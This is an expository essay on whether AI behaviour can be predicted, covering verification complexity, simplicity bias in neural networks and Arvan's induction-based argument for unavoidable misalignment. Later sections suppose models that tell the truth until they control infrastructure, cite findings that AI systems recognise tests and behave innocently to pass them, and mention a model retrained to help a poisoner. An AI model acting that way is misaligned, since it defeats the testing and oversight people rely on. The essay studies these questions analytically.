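Running the original rule for *N* steps and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and running the new rule for one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But we can replace each block of three cells with one coarse cell, coloured black only if all three are black. The coarse row follows Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black too, so solid black regions shrink steadily from both ends. If a region starts with 100 all-black blocks, we can work out without a simulation that the last of them will disappear after 150 steps of Rule 146.

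Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. The researchers don't know whether coarse-graining these rules is impossible or their search was too small.

The 240 rules include some whose coarse version is as complicated as the original, so coarse-graining did not make all of them easier to predict. Rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules proven universal, does have a predictable coarse version, but it is trivial. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can never arise under Rule 110 unless it was there at the start. If a coarse cell is black only when its block shows that pattern, the coarse row is white from the first step onwards.

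Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more informative case in a universal automaton with 14 colours by Albert and Culik. Albert and Culik had left some entries in the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that a cell keeps its present colour. By grouping cells in pairs, they found a coarse version with four colours in which nothing ever changes. It tracks three kinds of structure that persist forever in the original, whatever else the automaton computes.

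Universality therefore doesn't rule out exact predictions about the distant future. But the system, not the observer, determines which coarse features follow a simple rule. We could start a universal automaton so that a certain block turns black if and only if a given program halts. No decidable coarse version could track that block's colour for every program, because it would then solve the halting problem. So coarse-graining helps only if the feature we care about is one of the predictable ones.

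### Machines with limited memory

A deterministic machine with finitely many states must either halt or repeat itself forever. If it has *b* bits of memory, including everything that can affect its next step, it has at most 2^*b* states, so running it for 2^*b* steps shows whether it will ever halt.

A memory of *b* = 100 bits holds only about 12 characters of text, but 2^*b* is about 1.27 × 10^30. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

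That is the worst case, but if the machine's rule were chosen at random from all the rules on those states, its first repetition would come after a number of steps about 1.25 times the square root of the number of states, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 16 days. So the gap between typical and worst cases is very large for finite machines too, although real machines, like real programs, aren't chosen at random.

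A language model has far more states. With a context of a million tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of full contexts is

$$(10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

This equals about 16.6 million bits, or two megabytes. Shorter contexts add almost nothing to the total. A model producing a billion tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10^26 by now. Even the square root of the number of contexts, 10^2,500,000, is far larger. It is a theorem that such a model must halt or repeat itself, but nobody could find out which it will do by counting steps up to the limit.

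The argument also assumes that the same context always leads to the same next token. If the model picks its tokens partly at random, it can return to an earlier context and then continue differently. If the stop token always has some chance of being next, that chance never falls below some positive minimum, because there are finitely many contexts. The model will then eventually stop with probability 1, though it might take a very long time. This no longer follows if the decoding method excludes unlikely tokens, which may include the stop token.

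A cap on output length makes prediction much easier. If a model stops after at most 10,000 tokens, anyone with a copy of the model and its random seed can find out exactly what it will do with a given prompt by running it, which takes no more computation than generating one ordinary reply.

A cap does not make it easy to predict the replies to all prompts, because there are still about 10^5,000,000 possible prompts. Developers who want to know that no prompt will elicit a password can, in theory, try them all. A faster check would need a method that covers many prompts at once.

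### Checking every input at once

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within some range makes a network violate a given condition. Agarwal (2026) recounts in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem (here, an input that violates the condition), but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

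The problem is hard because each ReLU unit can either pass its value on or output zero. Once we fix the pattern of which units do which, the network is a linear function, and finding a violation is a routine calculation. But 300 units can have 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

Verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as solving logical puzzles, because ReLU units can act as logic gates. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − *x* is "not *x*", and max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) is "*x* and *y*". A network can therefore check whether an assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of logical constraints. It can detect invalid inputs such as 0.5 by using another unit to help compute *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which for inputs between 0 and 1 is zero only at 0 and 1. Each such puzzle can thus be written as a question about a ReLU network, so a fast verifier for every ReLU network could quickly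 solve every such puzzle.

Transformers raise a further problem because their inputs can vary in length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts at least one input. The encoders it covers read a whole input in one pass and either accept or reject it. A verifier would need to solve this problem to prove, for example, that a filter never approves a text that breaks some rule.

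With unlimited precision, the question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every encoder, whether it accepts some input. An encoder always finishes and cannot carry out long computations on its own, but it can check a record of one supplied in its input. Sälzer and colleagues use a tiling problem, which asks whether tiles can fill a grid so that neighbouring edges match. Like the grids in Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a correct tiling can be a record of a computation. The encoder only has to check that a tiling written out in its input obeys the matching rules.

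Questions about an architecture can be undecidable even if it isn't Turing-complete, as long as the network can check arbitrarily long inputs. They remain undecidable when the number of digits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Fixing the number of digits makes them decidable, because the network can then no longer distinguish all positions in a long input.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers a different model with fixed precision, in which each position attends to exactly one other. The table shows how hard it is in each case to determine whether a transformer accepts at least one input. From easiest to hardest, the classes are NP, NEXPTIME (where even checking a solution may take exponential time) and EXPSPACE (where a solver may need exponential memory).

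| Transformer | Inputs | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, unlimited or logarithmic precision | Any length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder, unlimited or logarithmic precision | Up to a limit written as tally marks | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder, unlimited or logarithmic precision | Up to a limit written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
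| Encoder, fixed precision, position codes that repeat | Any length | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder, fixed precision, any position codes | Any length | Decidable, at least as hard as NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| One-position attention, fixed precision | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

The notation for the length limit matters because these classes measure time against the length of the question. A limit of a million takes 20 binary digits to write, but an input at that limit has a million tokens. If the same limit is written in tally marks, the question is at least as long as the longest input it covers.

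Bergsträßer and colleagues' result holds because, as they show, small transformers can count up to 2^(2^*N*), where the size of the transformer grows only as a power of *N*. For *N* = 10, this is about 10^308. A small transformer can therefore reject every input anyone could ever write down but accept a far longer one. A verifier that covers inputs of every length must be able to detect this, even though it will never affect a user with a context window of a million tokens. Some of the worst-case difficulty thus comes from inputs that nobody could supply, although the problem is still NP-complete when input length is limited.

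### What verifiers can do

Verifiers exist despite these results because the results concern the worst case. Agarwal describes two main kinds. Solvers such as Marabou always give the right answer for ReLU networks and linear conditions, but may take exponential time. Tools such as α-β-CROWN are faster and calculate limits on each unit's value over a bounded range of inputs. They never verify a network that violates the condition, but may fail to verify one that meets it.

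How much these tools can manage depends more on the number of units that can switch on or off within the chosen range than on the number of weights. For slight alterations to a single photograph, most units will stay on or stay off throughout. If only 20 units can switch, there are about a million patterns to check, even in a network with a million units. Across all possible photographs, almost every unit can switch. A verifier may therefore be able to prove that changing a few pixels in a particular photograph of a cat won't make the network label it a dog, but this falls far short of proving that the network recognises cats in general.

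Verification tools for transformers were even weaker when Sälzer and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. None of the methods they found for verifying safety properties was complete, so each could fail to confirm a property that the transformer had. These methods also require the property to be stated mathematically, which is hard to do for honesty or harmlessness.

Agarwal argues that a second obstacle would remain even if NP-complete problems turned out to be easy. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so a bad network might agree with a good one on all of them. Agarwal's example is a network that outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Networks with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tries no input in that gap cannot tell them apart.

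That argument is sound for testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the weights. In this example θ is the only weight, and reading it is enough to tell whether the network is aligned. Proof tools like those above also use the weights, which is how they can cover infinitely many inputs without trying each one.

### What is still unpredictable in a finite system

Undecidability disappears for a deployed model with a fixed window, fixed precision and a cap on its output, because exhaustive search would answer any precise question about its replies. Agarwal, whose theorem includes an undecidability result, accepts that the result doesn't cover such models. The position is less clear for an agent that can save files and rent more storage. Its memory is finite at every moment, but if nothing limits how much it can add, there is no fixed *b* for which we could count to 2^*b*. As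 long as it can pay for more storage, such an agent may be better described, for practical purposes, as a Turing machine.

A weaker form of irreducibility still applies to finite systems. For any finite set of prompts, a table of the model's replies would be a perfect shortcut once someone had compiled it. We can therefore call a finite system irreducible only if we count the computation needed to prepare a prediction as well as to make it. Even then, irreducibility is no great obstacle if the model answers a prompt in a few seconds, because running a copy takes the same few seconds. It matters much more for an agent that works for months, since a forecast that takes months is useless.

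Infeasibility is the barrier to prediction that applies best to typical and finite systems, mainly for questions about every input. For ReLU networks, it rests on the unproven assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. The result for the fixed-precision transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues studied doesn't need that assumption, because EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. But both results cover every possible setting of the weights, so they show that some networks are very hard to verify, and designers can still look for one that is easier.

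Finite memory has no bearing on surprise, which depends on what the observer knows.

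## What an architecture can express and what training produces

The claim that an architecture can compute almost any function is about its expressivity, the set of functions it can compute across all possible settings of its weights. Expressivity is separate from learnability, which is whether a training procedure can reach a given function with feasible amounts of data and time. Training gives a deployed network one setting of its weights, so the network computes only one of the functions its architecture can express. That a sufficiently powerful learner can in principle exhibit any behaviour is therefore not a reason to expect just any behaviour from a deployed network.

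Expressivity is cheap. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2*n* + *d* weights can give any labels whatever to *n* examples of *d* numbers each. One way to build it goes as follows:

1. Use *d* weights to turn each example into a single number, chosen so that no two examples get the same one.
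2. Put these numbers in order and give each of *n* units a threshold just below one of them. The first unit then responds to every example, the second to all but the first example, and so on.
3. Set the *n* output weights one at a time. The first gives the first example its label, the second corrects the second example without disturbing the first, and so on.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per photograph, so 123,072 weights are enough for a network to label the collection in any way. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on it had 1.2 million weights. But we can't use the construction to predict which labels a trained network will give to new photographs.

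### Inputs longer than those in training

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested what architectures learn in practice. It ranked 15 tasks by the memory they require. The easiest tasks, such as reporting whether a string contains an odd number of ones, need a fixed amount of memory regardless of input length. Reversing a string requires a stack, and duplicating one requires a tape that grows with the input. The team trained 20,910 networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500.

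The table gives the percentage of output symbols each architecture got right on the longer strings, for the best of ten random starting points. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent network | Transformer | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones | Fixed | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
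| Duplicate a string | Tape | 50 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | Tape | 50 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Tape | 50 | 52 | 53 | 59 |

Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, but in experiments by Delétang and colleagues these networks couldn't learn to reverse a string. More training data didn't help, even when the networks were large enough to fit the training strings perfectly. Delétang and colleagues suggest that because gradient descent cannot search all possible weights, training may make a Turing-complete architecture non-universal in practice.

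That may well be right, but training isn't the only possible explanation. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof requires exact arithmetic and as many steps as the computation takes, and these networks had neither. The transformers in the main experiment had to answer in one pass, without the intermediate text that their universality depends on. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that when an architecture failed, some setting of the weights might still have solved the task.

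When the researchers looked inside a stack network that had learned to reverse strings, they found that it put each symbol on the stack until the input ended and then took them off in reverse order. Anyone who knows this can predict the network's output for a string of 10,000 symbols without running it, though small numerical errors may accumulate on very long strings.

### Teaching a transformer to copy its tape

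Transformers do much better when they can write out their work in the right format. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained them on worked solutions in which each line copies the previous one with a few small changes, like successive states of a Turing machine's tape. To add 4324 and 139, the model removes the last digits, 4 and 9, and writes down 3 with a carry of 1. The next line has 432 and 13 left to add. Three more steps extend the answer to 63, 463 and 4463.

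Earlier attempts to train on worked solutions had mostly given little improvement on longer inputs. Hou and colleagues combined their worked solutions with a scheme in which some attention heads attend only to the nearest few tokens, while the others attend to all tokens but get no information about position. This scheme had already helped transformers copy long strings, which is most of what the format of their worked solutions requires.

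After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time. It was 97% accurate when multiplying 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers. Transformers trained on inputs of 50 tokens also learned to execute randomly chosen Turing machines on inputs of more than 100 tokens. The paper proves that transformers can carry out this procedure for any Turing machine.

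So the 2022 failures were partly due to format and were not permanent limits of transformers. Still, handling twice the training length is far from universality. Adding 100-digit numbers takes about 100 steps, so 98% accuracy means roughly one error in 5,000 steps. At that rate, a computation of 10,000 steps would be correct only about 13% of the time.

Hou and colleagues also repeated the training from five sets of starting weights, and accuracy on the longer additions varied considerably. The architecture and the task were the same each time, so expressivity cannot explain the variation.

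### Which functions networks favour

Some functions are much easier to reach than others. A function that takes seven bits and returns one bit has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. We can write it as a string of 128 answers, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 in 10^39.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a network that can express almost all of these functions, gave it random weights up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. The function in place *r* on the resulting list had a probability of about

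$$P(r) = \frac{1}{128 \ln 2 \cdot r} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

According to this formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, about 4 × 10^36 times as often as it would if all functions were equally likely. The common functions were all simple. The formula was fitted to the functions that appeared in the sample, so applying it to the rarest ones is an extrapolation.

An exact result is known for a much simpler network, a single unit that takes seven numbers, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if their weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If all seven weights are negative, the sum is never above zero, so the unit always returns 0. When each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens with probability 1/2^7 = 1/128. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*,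 prove more generally that the unit returns 1 on exactly *t* of the 128 possible inputs with probability 1/128 for every *t* from 0 to 127. Only one function returns 1 on no inputs, so that function has probability 1/128, whereas many functions share the 1/128 for *t* = 64.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias in deeper networks. They defined the complexity *K* of a function by how far a standard compression method can shorten its string of 128 answers. A string such as 0101… shrinks to almost nothing, while a string of coin tosses hardly shrinks at all. In an ordinary network with random weights, the probability of a function *f* falls off roughly as

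$$P(f) \sim 2^{-K(f)}.$$

The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*, which cancels the fall in each function's probability. Adding 10 to *K* makes each function about 1,000 times less likely, but there are about 1,000 times as many of them. A network with random weights is therefore about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as another. Although any particular complex function is very unlikely, it is not unlikely that the network computes some complex function.

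The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better on the test than guessing. The ordinary network did far better when the target was simple. For comparison, the researchers weakened the network's bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a much wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex functions, and the network did much worse on simple targets. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

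A thousand runs from different starting weights produced many different functions. Mingard and colleagues could still predict the main trends in their complexity by combining how often random weights produce functions of each complexity with how well such functions tend to fit the data. The network could express all 2^128 functions, but its behaviour after training was statistically predictable. The team found similar patterns with small image collections, although those systems were too large for the full calculation.

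### Why a simple function should be the right one

A preference for simple functions is useful only if simple functions tend to predict new examples well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that explanations of this kind rely on simplicity's good reputation. The theorems about simplicity in classical learning theory concern sets of functions. If a learner can choose only from a sufficiently limited set, its performance in training is a good guide to its performance on new examples, even if every function in the set is complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no such theorem about the simplicity of an individual function, which also depends on the language used to describe the function.

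Valle Pérez and colleagues do offer a guarantee. Let *P* be the probability that a network with random weights happens to fit all *m* training examples. Suppose that training picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their probability under random weights. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the expected error ε on examples from the same source satisfies

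$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

With 64 random examples of a seven-bit function and δ = 0.05, *P* is at least 1/89 if the target is the most common function, and the error is at most about 18%. If all functions were equally likely, *P* would typically be about 1/2^50, because 64 random draws cover only about 50 different inputs. The limit on the error would then be about 49%, hardly better than guessing.

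This theorem would hold just as well for a network that favoured complicated functions, provided the data favoured the same ones. So I think Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the result depends on a substantive assumption about the world, that real data have the kind of structure networks favour. The assumption seems to hold well enough for photographs, but it could fail for a new kind of data.

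### Networks can also memorise noise

A bias can make some functions harder to learn without making them impossible to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. An Inception network, a common design for recognising images, reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing, whereas the same network trained on the true labels scored between 86% and 89%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted about a million random labels from 1,000 classes with 95.2% accuracy. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

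Gradient descent can reach too many functions for the classical theorems to apply, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. If it could reach only a limited set, it would have failed to fit the random labels in this experiment.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks learned the pattern in the remaining true labels while memorising the false ones. A trained network can thus combine a sensible general rule with many arbitrary exceptions.

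### Exceptions on rare inputs

Simplicity bias does little to prevent a single exception to a simple rule. Consider a function that returns 0 on all but one of 128 possible inputs. Describing it takes seven more bits than describing the rule alone, because we must also name the exceptional input. If probability falls as 2^−*K*, each such function is about 128 times less likely than the function that always returns 0. But there are 128 of them, so together they are about as likely as that function. The theorem about a single unit gives an exact example, since the unit returns 1 on exactly one input with probability 1/128, the same as for no inputs.

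The calculation gives the same result for longer inputs. With 100 bits, naming the exception takes 100 more bits, and there are 2^100 inputs that could be exceptional. The bias makes any particular exception very unlikely, but it doesn't make it very unlikely that one exists somewhere. This argument is rough, since it treats the 2^−*K* rule as exact and ignores the extra bits needed to say that there is an exception. It still suggests that simplicity bias and the error limit above, which concerns only the average error, are weak protection against an attacker who searches for exceptions.

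Simplicity can also cause surprises. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution that appears to solve a hard problem probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, "green background" is a simpler rule than any rule about the shape of cows. It will work on other photographs from the same collection but fail on a cow on a beach. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, too, the function that the ordinary network learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

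### What universality leaves unexplained

Zhang and colleagues used their experiment to reject several explanations of why networks generalise. One was the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that an architecture can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is the same whether the training labels are true or random, so it cannot explain why only the network trained on true labels recognises new photographs.

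For the same reason, universality cannot explain behaviour. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* reports that networks with random weights can run a universal machine, given an outer loop and a trained codebook, just as Llama 4 can with its prompt. When asked a question, an untrained network produces gibberish and Llama 4 produces an answer, but both are universal, so universality cannot account for the difference.

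Someone who distrusts the codebook can compare two trained models instead. Suppose one refuses to help a poisoner, and the other is a copy that further training has made willing to help. Both might execute all 1,857 rules of the universal system correctly. The halting problem would then be undecidable for both when run in the loop, and a forecast based on universality alone would be the same for both. To tell which one will help the poisoner, we would need to know something about their weights, their training or their past behaviour.

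## What a record of past behaviour shows about future behaviour

To judge whether a language model will help a poisoner, people usually ask it many dangerous questions and infer from the answers how it will respond to everyone else. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that this inference never works, because infinitely many rules fit any set of answers. If he is right, AI is unpredictable whether or not it is Turing-complete.

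### Could, would and has

The claims that a model could help a poisoner, that it would, and that it has all need different evidence.

A saved conversation can establish that a model has helped a poisoner. That is a fact about the model's record, meaning what people have observed it do so far. The claim that it would help a poisoner is about its disposition, meaning what it would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions have occurred. For example, a model may be disposed to reveal a password in reply to a prompt that nobody has ever typed.

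Saying that a network "could" behave in some way sometimes means only that its architecture can express the behaviour for some setting of its weights, or that the behaviour has some tiny probability. In the second sense, a program that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random could write a correct proof of a hard theorem, since it has some chance of producing any text, but nobody would call it a capable mathematician.

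Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional, on which someone can swim if they would succeed in swimming were they to try. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this idea to AI. On this analysis, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing tokens.

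We can test whether an output is directed at a task by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we replace the plus sign with the word "plus". If it is following an earlier instruction to answer 57 to everything, its answer won't change with the numbers, and the correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add.

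On this analysis, one failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a different prompt might bring success. A high score is also weak evidence that the model has the capability if it memorised the answers during training. Training a model to refuse may change how often it uses its capabilities without removing them. The analysis is less helpful if no prompt ever leads the model to attempt a task, because we then have no attempts from which to judge whether it would succeed.

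A model has a capability if it can do something under one favourable set of conditions, but a claim about its disposition must specify the conditions under which it will behave a certain way. Evidence for that claim has to come from the model's behaviour under those conditions or similar ones, or from knowledge of how the model works. Arvan denies that any such evidence is good enough.

### Arvan's argument

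In January 2025, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan summarised a proof he had published in the journal AI & Society. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model can face endlessly many situations, and it might have learned any of endlessly many functions.
2. Researchers can observe it in only a few of these situations. Some they cannot safely create, such as one in which it really controls critical infrastructure.
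3. For every function that behaves well in all situations, there are infinitely many that behave equally well in every situation observed so far and badly in some later one.
4. So researchers cannot find out which function the model has learned until it misbehaves.

Arvan compares the function "tell humans the truth" with a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lies after that. All data from before that date fit both functions equally well. The date has now passed, but the same argument works with a later one.

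He thinks that research into a model's inner workings has the same weakness, because it also produces finite evidence. He concludes that people can keep AI adequately aligned only the way they keep one another in line, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

Step 3 is easy to prove if prompts can be any length. If we change only the answer that a model's learned function gives to one untested prompt, the new function still fits every test. There are infinitely many untested prompts, so infinitely many functions fit the tests. With a finite context window, the number of alternatives is finite but far too large for testing to eliminate them all.

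The argument doesn't depend on Turing-completeness. Arvan's deceptive rule is to tell the truth before a set date and lie from then on. A program can follow it with a clock and one comparison, without loops or unlimited memory. Even a pocket calculator that has added correctly for years might be built to give wrong answers after a certain date.

The argument doesn't need undecidability either. Undecidability is a problem even for someone who has the whole program, whereas Arvan's observer has only the outputs. Reading the program with the clock would immediately show how it will behave.

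### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

Arvan's argument is a version of the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. *Trans Humeanism the problem of induction revisited*, an essay that applies the problem to AI alignment, gives the usual example of someone in a park who sees only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Hume argued that nothing guarantees such conclusions. Defending them on the grounds that similar inferences have worked before would be circular, because it assumes that past success predicts future success.

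The philosopher Nelson Goodman added a further problem in the twentieth century. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From the same evidence, we could predict that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, because the earlier ones were green, or that it will be blue, because the earlier ones were grue.

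According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the only reason Goodman could find to prefer "green" was that people have long used the word to classify things and justify their conclusions. The paper argues that machine-learning researchers now face a similar problem. A neural network doesn't share our habits of classification, and it may rely on fine patterns in images that people ignore. So a network may have learned a rule that seems bizarre to us.

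Saul Kripke drew a related problem from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) applies it to language models. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 plus 57. They answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", where

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

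If so, they should have answered 5. All their past sums fit both meanings, and the sceptic asks what fact about them makes it true that they meant addition.

Kripke's problem is about meaning, and we can predict a network's output without solving it. If we have a copy of the network, we can give it 68 plus 57 and see what it prints. Its weights determine the answer, however we interpret its use of "plus". Kripke's problem is a bigger obstacle when we want to know what goal a network has learned, because a goal described in words can be read in many ways. Arvan treats doubts about how to interpret a model as doubts about what it will do.

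### People, bridges and processors

The same reasoning applies to everything we rely on. A colleague's twenty-year record of honesty is consistent with the rule "be honest until offered a large enough bribe", and a bridge's century of standing is consistent with the theory that steel will lose its strength next spring. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of gravity, whose record is consistent with theories that it will stop in 2027, 2028 or any later year.

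The argument that finite evidence can never support a prediction also applies to Arvan's remedy, which is to keep an AI in line with punishment and reward. If these incentives have worked so far, that record fits the rule "respond to incentives until 2030". If the argument is right, we have no reason to expect incentives to go on working.

The LessWrong question suggests that AI differs from gravity because we may reasonably assume that nature follows simple laws, while a learning algorithm can have complicated effects that nobody intended. This is a fair objection to the view that a good record is enough to predict future behaviour. It also moves the dispute from how many rules fit the evidence to how likely each rule is.

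Arvan holds that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because misaligned functions that fit the evidence vastly outnumber aligned ones. But the number of rules doesn't determine their probability. Suppose that, before any observations, we give a probability of 1/2 to the rule "always tell the truth". We then give 1/4 to "lie from day 1", 1/8 to "lie from day 2", 1/16 to "lie from day 3", and so on. There are infinitely many deceptive rules and only one honest one, but the deceptive rules have a total probability of only 1/2. After *n* days without a lie, the odds in favour of honesty are

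$$\frac{1}{2} : \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}} = 2^n : 1,$$

which is 1,024 to 1 after ten days.

This example makes testing look better than it is, because we can find out whether a model lies on day 10 by waiting ten days. Suppose instead that we assign a 1% probability to the rule "tell the truth until you control critical infrastructure". Until the model has such control, this rule and the honest rule predict the same result in every test, so no number of these tests can change the odds between them. This is the part of Arvan's argument that holds, and evidence against such a rule must therefore come from outside the test record.

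Training favours simple functions, which makes any particular arbitrary exception to a network's past behaviour unlikely. This is only modest reassurance that the behaviour will continue, since there are many possible exceptions and a simple rule can also be a bad one.

Knowing the mechanism can rule out much more. A language model with fixed weights has no clock, so it can start lying on a certain date only if something in its input indicates the date. Developers can therefore put future dates in its prompts and see what it does. They can also pretend that the model controls a power station, but this test works only if the pretence is convincing enough. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites findings by Schoen and colleagues that AI systems can recognise tests and behave innocently to pass them. If a model can tell tests from real use, a clean test record is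 evidence only of how it tends to behave in tests.

*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that we need to understand how a system is organised as a whole to anticipate how it will respond in unexplored contexts. Arvan would reply that any such understanding rests on finite observations. But developers have all of a network's weights, so they don't have to infer them from a sample. However, they usually don't understand what billions of weights do together.

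Computer chips are a precedent for relying on proof as well as tests. In 1994, Intel spent $475 million recalling its Pentium processor, which got some divisions wrong. There are 2^128 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers to divide, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. By Arvan's reasoning, nobody could ever trust a chip to divide. A commenter replying to *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* points out that Intel turned to formal verification, which proves that a design is correct without trying every input, and has avoided another major recall for a design mistake. The same commenter mentions the programming language Rust, whose checks eliminate a whole class of memory errors without any testing.

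These examples show that testing isn't the only possible source of assurance, but they don't show that developers have a better one for language models yet. The commenter admits that Rust took decades of work and that alignment is a much harder problem. Honesty also lacks the kind of exact definition that Intel's engineers had for division.

### What a clean test record establishes

Statisticians can draw firm conclusions from finite tests, but they need an assumption that Arvan would reject. Suppose that a model fails with the same probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − *p*)^3000. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with such a record, set this to 5%:

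$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For clean records of other lengths, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

A failure rate of 0.1% still allows about a million failures in a billion uses. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show this. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take about three billion trials without a failure.

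The trials must also be independent. If testers write 100 questions and phrase each one in 30 ways, they have 3,000 prompts, but the model may well respond to all the versions of a question the same way. In the worst case, they learn no more than they would from 100 trials, and the limit rises to about 3%.

The limit holds whichever of the endlessly many possible functions the model has learned, even a deceptive one, as long as the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts it will receive in use. But nobody can draw a random sample from next year's prompts. Arvan's deceptive function passes the tests because it misbehaves only in situations that the sample leaves out. An attacker searching for a weakness also sends prompts that are nothing like a random sample.

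### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test that records only success or failure wastes information. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal today may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing something dangerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that testers haven't yet seen. It does so because a test may include a few thousand queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

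They call the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. Most queries have a very low one, so the danger comes mainly from the few with the highest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often grows according to a power law,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. They estimate these constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extend the curve to larger values of *n*.

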